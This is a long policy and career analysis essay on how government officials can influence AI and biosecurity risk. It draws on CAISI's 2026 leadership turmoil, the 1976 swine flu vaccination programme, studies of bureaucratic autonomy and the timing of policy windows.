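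The most durable AI policy of the period was much less ambitious. In December 2020, Trump ordered agencies to publish lists of the ways they used AI. Congress made this a legal duty two years later, and the requirement has outlasted both changes of president since 2020. Agencies listed about 700 uses in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, according to *As the Federal Government races to adopt AI*, a TechRadar article by a Brookings Institution researcher. The lists probably lasted because a statute required them and neither party objected to them. They also required little of anyone outside government, which made them easier to keep but limited how much risk they could reduce.

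### The specialists who came and went

Biden's order also began a hiring drive. The White House said agencies had used it to hire more than 250 AI specialists by October 2024. TechRadar found that fewer than 3 percent of the government's technical job adverts since 2016 had explicitly asked for AI skills, but the share reached about 8 percent by 2024. About a third of the AI adverts used faster hiring procedures, compared with a fifth of other technical adverts.

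The next year, the Trump administration pushed out nearly 20,000 technology, data and telecommunications employees across the government (Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026)). Most were not AI specialists, and it is unclear how many of the 250 recruits were among them.

The losses at the IRS are better documented. Officials told GAO that 63 AI staff left its research and analytics group between January and May 2025, about 10 percent of the whole group. Some retired or accepted an offer to resign, while others were probationary employees who lost their jobs or went on long-term leave. The IRS later rehired some of the probationary staff but moved many of them to other work because so many colleagues had left. A separate AI team under the chief technology officer lost half its people and stopped supporting 10 of its 11 projects,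 at least temporarily. The team that oversaw AI across the agency lost more than three-quarters of its staff.

These people mostly worked on fraud detection and taxpayer services, so their departure had little direct effect on catastrophic risk. However, a team that tests dangerous models could lose its staff in the same way. The IRS also had an indefinite hiring freeze, and federal agencies could hire only one person for every four who left. Under those rules, a specialist who stays is almost impossible to replace, but may achieve nothing if managers move them to a different job.

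Changes in civil service protection make such losses easier. Most career officials can appeal against dismissal, but those on probation, usually in their first year or two, have far weaker rights. Many people recruited in a hiring drive are therefore easier to dismiss if the government changes soon afterwards. In April 2025 Trump ordered that recruits would lose their jobs at the end of probation by default. That order is the source of the certification rule in CAISI's job notice.

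In February 2026 the government's personnel office finalised a rule creating Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career officials who influence policy. The office estimated that about 50,000 posts could move into it. Agencies still hire these officials on merit but can dismiss them without the usual appeal, so the posts with the most discretion may now be among the least secure. The administration argues that an elected president must be able to remove people who obstruct his policies.

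### CAISI in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI. He lost the post after four days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The department said it had decided "to move in a different direction" while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. MeriTalk cites a *Washington Post* report that he had to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The company was in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared it a "supply chain risk" after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its technology. If the *Post* is right, Burns was forced out because of his recent experience inside a leading AI company, which was also his best qualification for the job.

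Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced him. On 2 June, Trump signed an order on AI and security requiring the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks, according to Sen. Budd's office (2026). A week later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the order (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*).

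There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals. But CAISI's reports had been useful even to people who cared little about AI safety. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican senator Ted Budd pointed out that the centre had publicly compared Chinese models with American ones and published serious security flaws. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects that outsiders cannot contest secret official decisions. CAISI still hadn't resumed publishing in November, five months after the reported pause.

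Fall resigned in July after about three months. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that Arvind Raman, the head of CAISI's parent agency NIST, would act as director. The Commerce Department said it might name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

By then Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force, run by four officials, to coordinate AI policy. It has no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who remained anonymous to protect current staff. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

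Critics of the arrangement fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be true, because a centre with direct access to the White House may have more influence over decisions and less freedom to contradict them. The halt in publishing began months before the new reporting line, so it is weak evidence about that change. But it suggests the White House could already restrain the centre when it was formally under the Commerce Department alone. The centre's budget was still $10 million a year, but the arrangement was too recent to have changed it.

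### The attempt to give CAISI a legal basis

Congress has been trying to establish the centre in law for more than two years. In 2024 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored a bill to create a centre for research on AI reliability and safety (Lucas, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas at Full Committee Markup*). The current version is H.R. 9363, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced on 18 June 2026 with four co-sponsors. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later and added work on standards for AI agents and on trends in AI systems that do AI research.

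The bill's $20 million a year would run from 2027 to 2032. In committee, Obernolte proposed raising it to $100 million, the figure in a broader draft bill he had released earlier that month (FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). He withdrew that amendment and another that would have removed a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). He admitted that nobody yet knew how much money or how many experts CAISI needed.

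A statute would make it much harder for a president to abolish the centre, but it would not necessarily have prevented the events of 2026. The administration could still dismiss a director, leave the post empty or stop publication, unless Congress specifically restricted those powers. Appropriations committees could also provide less than the authorised amount.

The bill will also lapse if it has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its supporters would have to start again. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House, and could revive the bill. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Obernolte's Democratic partner on another AI bill may go ahead without him. A separate proposal would require developers to submit powerful models to the NSA for review before release (MeriTalk's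 *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). Congress could therefore make CAISI permanent but give the most important testing to another agency.

The Super Intelligence Force has been working with companies on a voluntary accord they signed in September. In early December the companies said they would hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that a board overseeing their compliance would meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

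### What lasts

| Result of an official's work | How a later government can undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Pass another law, or withhold the money | Lists of agencies' AI uses, a legal duty since 2022, survived two changes of president |
| Regulation | Usually propose a repeal, take public comments and defend it in court | The reporting rule for AI developers was never finished, so no one had to repeal it |
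| Executive order | The president signs another order | Biden's AI order lasted less than 15 months |
| Technical standard | Withdraw or rewrite it, though users may go on following the old one | NIST published a voluntary guide to managing AI risks in 2023, which companies can use whatever the government does |
| Trained people | Dismiss them or move them to other work | Some former IRS specialists took their skills to other employers |

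The order of durability can vary. Export controls are regulations, but they are exempt from much of the usual procedure, which is one reason successive governments could change the chip rules so often. A popular executive order can also outlast a statute that Congress never funds.

Differences in how long policies last can be large enough to affect what an official should work on. Suppose, for illustration, that an executive order has a 30 percent chance of surviving each change of party in the White House and a statute has a 90 percent chance. After two changes, the order has a 9 percent chance of still being in force and the statute an 81 percent chance. Even if an official had only a one-in-three chance of getting the statute passed, the chance of it being in force after two changes would be 27 percent, three times that of the order. The order could still be the better choice if the danger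 is close, because it takes effect sooner.

How long a policy's benefits last also depends on what the policy was for. If an official used Biden's order to find and fix a security flaw, the fix remained valuable after the order was revoked, but a duty to report every new training run was valuable only while it was in force.

### How officials can make things worse

A mistaken policy does more harm if it lasts. 80,000 Hours lists several ways well-meaning officials might increase the risks from AI, and most have recent or historical parallels.

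Policy work can also backfire by tying an issue to a single party. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which they described as a vehicle for left-wing ideas. After that, an official who defended even its technical parts could look like an opponent of the new president. The unanimous committee vote for CAISI shows that the damage wasn't permanent, but by then the centre's supporters were presenting it as a way to promote security and innovation. An official may save an institution by dropping the word "safety", but the institution's priorities may still change.

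Officials can also give false reassurance. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models because of fears about hacking, then lifted the controls about two weeks later. Mitchell reported that, according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". The safeguards may have been that strong, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and CAISI was not publishing reports that would let others check. If testers' approval makes a company or a minister less careful than they would have been without a test, the testers could raise the risk even if each finding is accurate.

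Blocking useful technology can be just as harmful. In February 2020, when the US government's own COVID-19 test was faulty, the FDA required laboratories to get emergency authorisation before using tests they had developed themselves. It relaxed the rule on 29 February, after the virus had spread for weeks with very little testing. Officials were following a procedure meant to protect patients from unreliable tests, but the delay made it harder to detect the epidemic early.

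Finally, civil servants may have to carry out policies they think are wrong. For example, a CAISI researcher may be told not to publish a test result they believe the public should see. They can obey, object internally, use the legal channels for reporting wrongdoing if the order breaks the law, or resign. If a replacement would obey the same order, resigning doesn't get the result published, and the centre loses a good tester. But staying can make a bad policy more effective and respectable, and people easily find reasons to keep a job they like. An official can reduce this bias by deciding in advance what they would refuse to do. 80,000 Hours similarly advises people to rule out, where possible, any course of action that might have a big negative impact.

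### The 1976 swine flu vaccinations

The US swine flu vaccination programme of 1976 is the best-studied example of experts persuading a government to make a serious mistake. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), by the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg, reconstructs the decision from documents and interviews with the people involved.

In early 1976, influenza broke out at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and a recruit died on 4 February. Laboratories found that he and several others had a virus related to one that infects pigs. Specialists were alarmed because they believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, and because most people under 50 had no antibodies to it. Blood tests suggested that the virus had spread to hundreds of recruits, but it had made only about a dozen of them ill. Investigators found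 no outbreak elsewhere.

In March, David Sencer, the director of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), wrote an options paper recommending vaccination of the whole population before the next winter. He wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu but gave no probability. Neustadt and Fineberg later found that experts' private estimates had ranged from about 2 to 20 percent. The warning became stronger as it moved up the government. David Mathews, the health secretary, told the budget director that projections showed the virus killing a million Americans.

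Sencer's four options did not include making the vaccine, storing it and starting injections only if the virus reappeared. Russell Alexander, a member of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, had asked what evidence would justify switching from mass vaccination to a stockpile. His colleagues never worked out an answer. The argument against a stockpile was that influenza could spread across the country in weeks, while vaccinating everyone would take months.

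President Ford was then fighting for his party's nomination. On 24 March he asked a group of scientists, including the polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, whether anyone disagreed with the plan. Nobody did, and he announced it the same day. Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Ford had little choice, because if he refused and a pandemic came, Sencer's paper would show that he had ignored his own experts.

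Congress provided $135 million. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, so in August Congress made the government responsible for claims. By then the southern hemisphere's winter was nearly over without a swine flu epidemic, and Sabin had come to favour stockpiling the vaccine. The government still began vaccinations on 1 October.

More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by 16 December, when officials suspended the programme. Doctors had been reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Federal researchers counted 532 cases among recently vaccinated people. Some would have occurred anyway, but the researchers estimated that the vaccine had caused slightly less than one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 in all. Most patients recovered, though some died. The pandemic never came, so the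 vaccine prevented hardly any illness to offset this harm.

Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977, removed Sencer and then commissioned Neustadt and Fineberg's study. Its findings were convenient for him because he had removed Sencer, but the main facts are not in dispute. Neustadt and Fineberg blamed overconfidence in theories with little evidence behind them, experts' determination to make their superiors do the right thing, and a failure to plan for changing course. They also thought the government had committed itself in March to decisions it could have made later.

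Sencer never accepted that the decision was wrong. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), he and Donald Millar, who had run the programme, argued that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to do too little. They wrote that if swine flu had spread, the vaccine's protection would have far outweighed the small risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome.

Their defence of the March decision is fairly strong. Suppose that a pandemic would have killed 100,000 people whom advance vaccination could have saved. Even at a 2 percent chance of a pandemic, the programme would have saved 2,000 lives on average, compared with about 400 cases of a syndrome that most people survive and that no one had predicted. By October, after months without an outbreak, a reasonable estimate of that chance would have been much lower. At 0.1 percent, the expected benefit falls to 100 lives,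 which no longer clearly outweighs the harm. On these illustrative numbers, the worst mistake seems to have been treating making the vaccine and injecting it as a single decision. With almost no effort, officials could have set a date on which they had to justify starting the injections and agreed on a threshold for cancelling them.

### Should unelected experts steer policy?

The 1976 programme also supports an objection to seeking influence through government jobs. Sencer and his advisers were unelected, yet by the time Ford saw their plan he could hardly reject it. People who join the government because they already believe that AI or engineered viruses threaten civilisation might deliberately put elected leaders in the same position. The objection is stronger if a private donor with views on the subject pays their salaries.

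One reply is that elected leaders need help to judge technical dangers. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope is to have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts carry out policy in the public's interest. Without them, leaders would depend on someone else, most likely the companies that sell the technology. Congress also deliberately created a permanent civil service, and Congress can override officials, question them in public or cut their budgets.

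This reply justifies giving advice and using discretion that the law allows, but not exaggerating a danger or leaving out an option so that a minister has to agree. Sencer could have given Ford the range of probabilities, included the stockpile as an option and said what evidence would change his mind. Ford might well have approved mass vaccination anyway, but he would have made the choice himself and found it easier to reverse in the autumn.

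## When a government role makes the most difference

How much an official can achieve depends on several conditions, including timing. In 2020 the US government again set out to vaccinate the whole population quickly, this time against a disease that was already killing more than a thousand Americans a day. Operation Warp Speed, the programme that funded and bought COVID-19 vaccines, moved fast partly because several officials had prepared for such a crisis years earlier. Researchers have measured the effects of some conditions, such as freedom to act, but for others there is little more than practitioners' advice.

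### Timing

The standard account of policy windows comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which draws on interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy in the late 1970s. Kingdon describes three streams that mostly develop separately. Problems gain attention through crises, statistics and complaints. Specialists refine proposals, often for years before anyone important is interested. Politics changes with elections, public opinion and personnel. A window opens when a new problem or a political change lets someone join all three, and it closes when the government has acted, attention moves on or nobody has a workable proposal.

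Legislators may have very little time to write a law after a crisis. 80,000 Hours points out that Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Someone who starts thinking about a subject on the day of a crisis will probably be too late to shape a law like that.

By April 2020 everyone could see the problem. The politics were favourable too, because President Trump faced an election in November and Congress had approved billions of dollars in emergency funding. The preparation came from people in three quite different posts:

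- Barney Graham was a career scientist at the National Institutes of Health. He had helped work out how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system, and his laboratory was already working with Moderna on vaccines for possible pandemics. The first volunteer received their vaccine on 16 March, about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.
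- Robert Kadlec was a political appointee in charge of emergency preparedness at the health department. As a Senate aide, he had helped draft the 2006 law that created both his own post and BARDA, which could sign large contracts with vaccine makers.
- Peter Marks was a career official who ran the FDA's centre for vaccines. He and Kadlec sketched out the programme in April.

Companies normally wait for trial results before mass-producing a vaccine. Under the plan, the government would pay them to start while trials were still running. If a vaccine failed, taxpayers would lose the money, but no patient would receive a product that regulators hadn't reviewed. Alex Azar, the health secretary, backed the idea, and Trump announced it on 15 May with almost $10 billion available. Companies began shipping doses within days of the first authorisation in December.

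None of the three officials could have done this alone. Marks had no budget for buying vaccines, and Kadlec needed Azar and the White House to bring in the military, which handled much of the logistics. It is also hard to say how much the three officials sped up the vaccines. Pfizer took no US government money for development, although it had a $1.95 billion US order before its trial finished. Britain had set up a vaccine taskforce in April. Without the three officials, effective vaccines would probably have appeared at about the same time, but with fewer doses ready for Americans in the first months.

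A ready plan isn't enough without political support. In September 2021, the Biden White House published a plan to spend about $65 billion over seven to ten years on preparing for the next pandemic. Congress never provided anything close to that amount, even though the problem was obvious.

### Freedom to act

Officials with discretion can adapt to circumstances their superiors did not foresee. The best-known test of whether this helps is *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018), a study of the Nigerian federal civil service. In 2006 and 2007, the Nigerian government traced a sample of its social spending. Independent engineers and civil society groups visited each project and recorded how much of the planned work had been done. The data cover about 4,700 boreholes, roads, training courses and other projects, worth $800 million, from 63 organisations.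 Officials never started 38 percent of the projects and fully completed only 31 percent.

Rasul and Rogger also surveyed managers about how they managed their staff. One index measured autonomy, including how much flexibility mid-level staff had and whether they could help shape policy. Another measured how closely the organisation monitored performance and whether it rewarded good work. Several organisations often did the same kind of project (18 of them built boreholes), so the researchers could compare organisations doing similar work.

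In *Management and bureaucratic effectiveness*, Rasul, Rogger and Williams (2017) repeated the exercise in Ghana with 3,628 projects from 31 organisations. The table shows how much more or less likely a project was to be started or completed when its organisation scored one standard deviation higher on each index.

| Index | Nigeria, started | Nigeria, completed | Ghana, started | Ghana, completed |
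|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | +15% | +16% | +20% | +27% |
| Incentives and monitoring | −16% | −10% | −8% | −12% |

These are probably percentage points, given the kind of model used. Earlier drafts of the Nigerian study have slightly different numbers, but the direction is the same.

This pattern doesn't prove that autonomy causes success, because managers may give more freedom to teams that already perform well. The Nigerian management survey took place in late 2010, after the inspections, so earlier results could have influenced how managers behaved. According to a World Bank summary, Rasul and Rogger tested for this and found no sign of it. In Ghana, the results were weaker when the researchers used junior staff's descriptions of management instead of senior managers'. This is a little worrying, since junior staff should know how much freedom they have.

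In Nigeria, the association between performance management and project results was worse for complex projects and for those that needed larger teams. Preventing an engineered pandemic is also complex and hard to measure, so a target such as the number of models tested could easily distort an official's work. But biosecurity is very different from projects such as drilling boreholes, so the Nigerian findings may not apply to it.

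An experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, offers better evidence of cause and effect. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2020) found that giving procurement officers more autonomy cut the prices they paid by 9 percent without reducing quality. The effect was stronger when the official who monitored them tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. When the monitor did not cause delays, the extra time officers spent on procurement did not lower prices, and performance pay worked better. Autonomy therefore seems to matter most where supervision causes delays. A job applicant could learn a lot by asking how long approvals take.

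### Agreement with superiors

Officials who share their leaders' aims may work harder. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) tested this by matching US federal employees' personnel records with voter registrations. It then linked 15,187 procurement officers to about 1.1 million contracts for services and public works between 2004 and 2019.

The president's party changed in 2009 and 2017, so many officers served under presidents of both their own party and the other party while keeping the same job. Spenkuch and colleagues could therefore compare the same officer's results under each. When an officer and the president belonged to different parties, cost overruns were higher by about 1 percent of the contract's initial value. On a $10 million contract, that is an extra $100,000, or about 6 percent more than the average overrun. The effect was concentrated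 in large contracts with uncertain costs, where the officer's effort probably matters most. Complex contracts also had more delays.

Mismatched officers did not get noticeably harder contracts or a heavier workload. In staff surveys, federal employees reported working harder and feeling more attached to their organisation's mission when their own party held the White House. Lower morale is therefore a plausible explanation.

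The comparison is convincing because each officer serves as their own control, but the data leave out the Defense Department, which accounts for about 35 percent of such contracts. A data company also guessed party membership in 15 states that don't record it. Party is a poor measure of whether an official and a minister agree about AI or biosecurity, because members of the same party often differ on these issues.

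An effect of 1 percent is small compared with the differences between officers in the Russian procurement study, so the other party winning isn't a good enough reason for a capable official to resign from a routine job. Disagreement can matter much more for an adviser or agency head. Rick Bright ran BARDA until April 2020, when the health department moved him to a narrower job, a few weeks before Trump announced Operation Warp Speed. Bright said the department was punishing him for resisting the wide use of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had promoted, but the department disputed this. Whatever the reason, one of the government's most experienced vaccine officials was no longer running BARDA during the vaccine effort he had prepared for.

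Too much agreement can also be a problem. When President Ford asked his scientists in 1976 whether anyone objected to mass vaccination, nobody did. An official who agrees with their superiors on everything is easier to replace, because the superiors could probably find someone else who would make the same decisions. The most useful person may be someone who shares the leader's goal but knows a better way to reach it.

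### Expertise, seniority, time in post and personal fit

Rare expertise matters because officials can't fix a problem that nobody in their office can recognise. The study of federal specialists who helped states with Medicaid renewals found a large benefit from having a technical team, but no study has isolated the effect of a single AI or pandemic expert. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, says that COVID-19 turned long-time biosecurity specialists into trusted advisers on major decisions almost overnight. Expertise is wasted if managers assign experts to other work, as the US tax service did with some of its AI staff. An expert's background can also be a handicap. Collin Burns reportedly lost the top job at CAISI because he had worked for Anthropic.

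The case for seniority rests mostly on career advice. In its 2026 career review, 80,000 Hours says that political appointees tend to have more impact than civil servants because they set an agency's direction, but that people in relatively junior roles can also make a big difference because decision-makers often defer to experts. Both claims can be true if impact depends on discretion, which doesn't always come with rank. Frances Kelsey was the newest medical reviewer at the FDA, and in Kao and Ji's data a chief of staff added fewer bills than an ordinary legislative aide. Some congressional offices let junior staff write legislation while others are strictly hierarchical, and outsiders can rarely tell which without talking to people who have worked there.

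The evidence on whether long service helps is mixed. In Nigeria, autonomy was more strongly associated with finished projects in organisations where staff had served longer, which suggests that experienced officials make better use of freedom. But the association between monitoring and results was also worse in those organisations, perhaps because staff had learned how to game their targets. Both findings are about years in the civil service, not years in one post. As with Russian procurement officers, experience probably helps most in repetitive work, such as reviewing products. It may also be valuable in an office where turnover is so high that few people remember what the office did last year.

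Advice about personal fit has the least data behind it. Government jobs often involve long hours and frequent changes of colleagues, and 80,000 Hours warns that success in Washington depends on more than merit. It says that 20 to 30 informal conversations are not unusual for someone trying to enter a new area of policy there. Someone who dreads these conversations will probably struggle. The findings on morale by Spenkuch and colleagues are loosely related, since they suggest that officials do worse when they feel detached from their work. But fit also varies by task. Dean Ball, for example, could draft the AI Action Plan but said he lacked the skills to carry it out.

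### Seven roles compared

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, and individual posts vary a lot. Entry time is how long it usually takes to reach a post with some influence.

| Role | Discretion | Entry time | Job security | Persistence of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committee staff | High over wording, if the chair agrees | Several years, often through a member's office | Low, because elections can end the job | High for statutes |
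| White House adviser | High while the president's circle trusts them | Years of earlier experience | Low, and appointees usually leave with the president | Low for executive orders |
| Programme manager at DARPA | Very high within a budget | Direct entry after a career in research | Fixed term of a few years | Medium, since someone else must take up the results |
| Product reviewer at the FDA | High within the law | Years of professional training | High after probation | High, since a refusal stands until better evidence arrives |
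| AI tester | High over methods, none over release | Months for a specialist | Low at CAISI, where the first year may be a trial | Low to medium, since new models need new tests |
| Junior US civil servant | Low | Months to get in, then often many years | High after probation, though weaker since 2026 for policy posts | Depends on decisions by others |
| US state official | Medium to high | Often shorter than for a federal post | Varies, with legislative jobs tied to elections | High for statutes, unless Congress overrides them |

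No role does well on every measure. A committee aide can affect a lasting law but may lose their job at the next election. A junior civil servant has a fairly secure job but little to decide. The product reviewer looks best overall, but neither the United States nor Britain has an equivalent post for AI.

The best time to enter government also depends on who is in power. According to 80,000 Hours, 41 percent of mid-level and senior White House staff under Biden had Ivy League degrees, compared with 21 percent in Trump's first term. An applicant who spends years earning prestigious credentials could find that the next administration values them much less.

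### Britain and the United States

When ministers change in Britain, almost all officials stay, including the permanent secretary who runs each department. Ministers bring in only a few political advisers, far fewer people than a US president appoints, and permanent officials develop much of the policy. A British government usually has a majority in the House of Commons, so a proposal that officials have worked out with their minister has a good chance of becoming law.

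For this reason, the advice against starting in a junior civil service post may not apply in Britain. A fairly junior British policy official can draft options for a minister and usually keeps their job after an election. No one seems to have measured whether this gives them more influence than an American of the same rank has.

The difference between the two countries is smaller below the top. Spenkuch and colleagues found that political appointees held only about 0.24 percent of US federal posts between 1997 and 2019. About 80 percent of appointees were Democrats under Clinton and Obama, compared with about 30 percent under Bush and Trump. The share of Democrats among career officials barely changed, and these officials' party had no detectable effect on their promotion. But the data end before the dismissals of 2025 and the new rules that weaken protection for policy posts, so American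 civil servants may now have less security than they did in that period.

A Conservative government founded the UK's AI testing body, UK AISI, in 2023, and it survived Labour's victory in 2024. It now has a much larger budget than its US counterpart, CAISI, which has repeatedly lost its directors. The UK's permanent civil service probably helped, but Labour had also never promised to undo the institute's work, whereas Republicans had campaigned against Biden's AI order.

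Relying on permanent staff also has drawbacks. British officials often change posts every few years, because moving is a common route to promotion, and they can leave just as they come to understand a subject. For COVID-19 vaccines, Britain relied on an outsider as well as its permanent staff. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, pushed for the vaccine taskforce, and the venture capitalist Kate Bingham led it. Operation Warp Speed also hired an outsider, the former drug company executive Moncef Slaoui.

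The main advantage of an American post over a British one is that the US government has authority over most of the leading AI developers and important parts of the chip supply chain, while British testers have to persuade companies to cooperate. However, citizenship rules prevent many people from choosing between the two.

### When a state role beats a federal one

US states can move faster than Congress, partly because a single party often controls the whole legislature. Their staffs are also small, so a specialist can stand out more. In September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their plans for reducing catastrophic risks. The law also protects whistleblowers and sets up a system for reporting safety incidents. New York followed with its RAISE Act. A large company may find it easier to follow one state's rules everywhere than to operate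 differently in each state, so a California law can affect people outside California.

The main danger is pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. Congress considered a ten-year ban on certain state AI laws in June 2025. That December, Trump signed an executive order that aimed to weaken state AI rules through lawsuits and conditions on federal funding.

Suppose a good federal law is worth 100 units, and an applicant has a 10 percent chance of getting a relevant federal job, where they could be responsible for 5 percent of the law. Their expected contribution is 0.5 units. A similar state law is worth 30 units, but the applicant has a 40 percent chance of getting the state job and could be responsible for 15 percent of the law. Their expected contribution is then 1.8 units if federal law doesn't pre-empt the state law. On these invented numbers, the state job is better unless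 the chance of pre-emption is above about 72 percent.

A state role is most attractive in states where AI companies are based or whose market is too big for them to ignore. It is much less attractive in a small state with no such companies, or for problems the federal government handles, such as export controls. State work can lead to a federal job, but local contacts may be of little use in Washington. The pace can also be an obstacle. The Texas legislature does most of its work in five months every two years, so someone who arrives just after a session may wait a long time for the next one.

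### Whether there is time to prepare

People who expect the decisive choices about AI to be made soon have good reason to avoid slow career paths. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over most AI research during 2027 and a small group of executives and officials then making the crucial decisions. If something like this happens, a student who begins a three-year law degree in 2026 will graduate too late to influence those decisions.

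The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower process. In *AI as Normal Technology*, also from April 2025, they argue that AI's largest effects will take decades because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly. If so, governments will revisit the rules many times, and years of preparation can still be useful. Recent history partly supports this view. The United States issued its chip controls in 2022 and has changed them every year since, so an expert who missed the first decision has had several more chances to influence them.

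80,000 Hours took a position between these two in its November 2025 guide. It thinks the most important moments will probably come when companies first deploy AI systems powerful enough to lock in a particular future. It still considers some career capital worth building, except for people who are very confident that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) will probably arrive by 2027. It also says that people more often overestimate than underestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy. Its 2026 review adds another reason to start early: opportunities can come and go quickly, and people inside government can act on them.

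The value of further study depends heavily on when important decisions will be made. Suppose a three-year degree would make someone twice as effective, and only one decision matters. They would contribute nothing if the decision came during the degree, but twice as much if it came afterwards. Studying is then the better choice only if there is more than a 50 percent chance that the decision is at least three years away.

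But people also learn at work. 80,000 Hours says a strong congressional staffer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. If three years of work made someone 1.5 times as effective, the degree would be worthwhile only if the chance of a late decision were above two-thirds.

Even when windows recur, the student contributes more than the worker only if several later windows matter as much as the early one. With one important decision during the degree and one afterwards, the worker contributes 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 units and the student 2. The student draws level after two later decisions and moves ahead after three. Export controls may meet this condition, since governments keep revising them. A rule about testing a dangerous model before its first release is less likely to, because a rule adopted after release can't undo harm the model has already done.

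The disagreement matters most for people considering a PhD, which can take six years or more in the United States. 80,000 Hours generally advises against one for a policy career, though it makes exceptions for people who have already started and for some executive branch jobs where a doctorate is valued. Quicker routes such as fellowships are safer for someone who doesn't know which forecast is right, because they build skills for later while still allowing work on an early decision.
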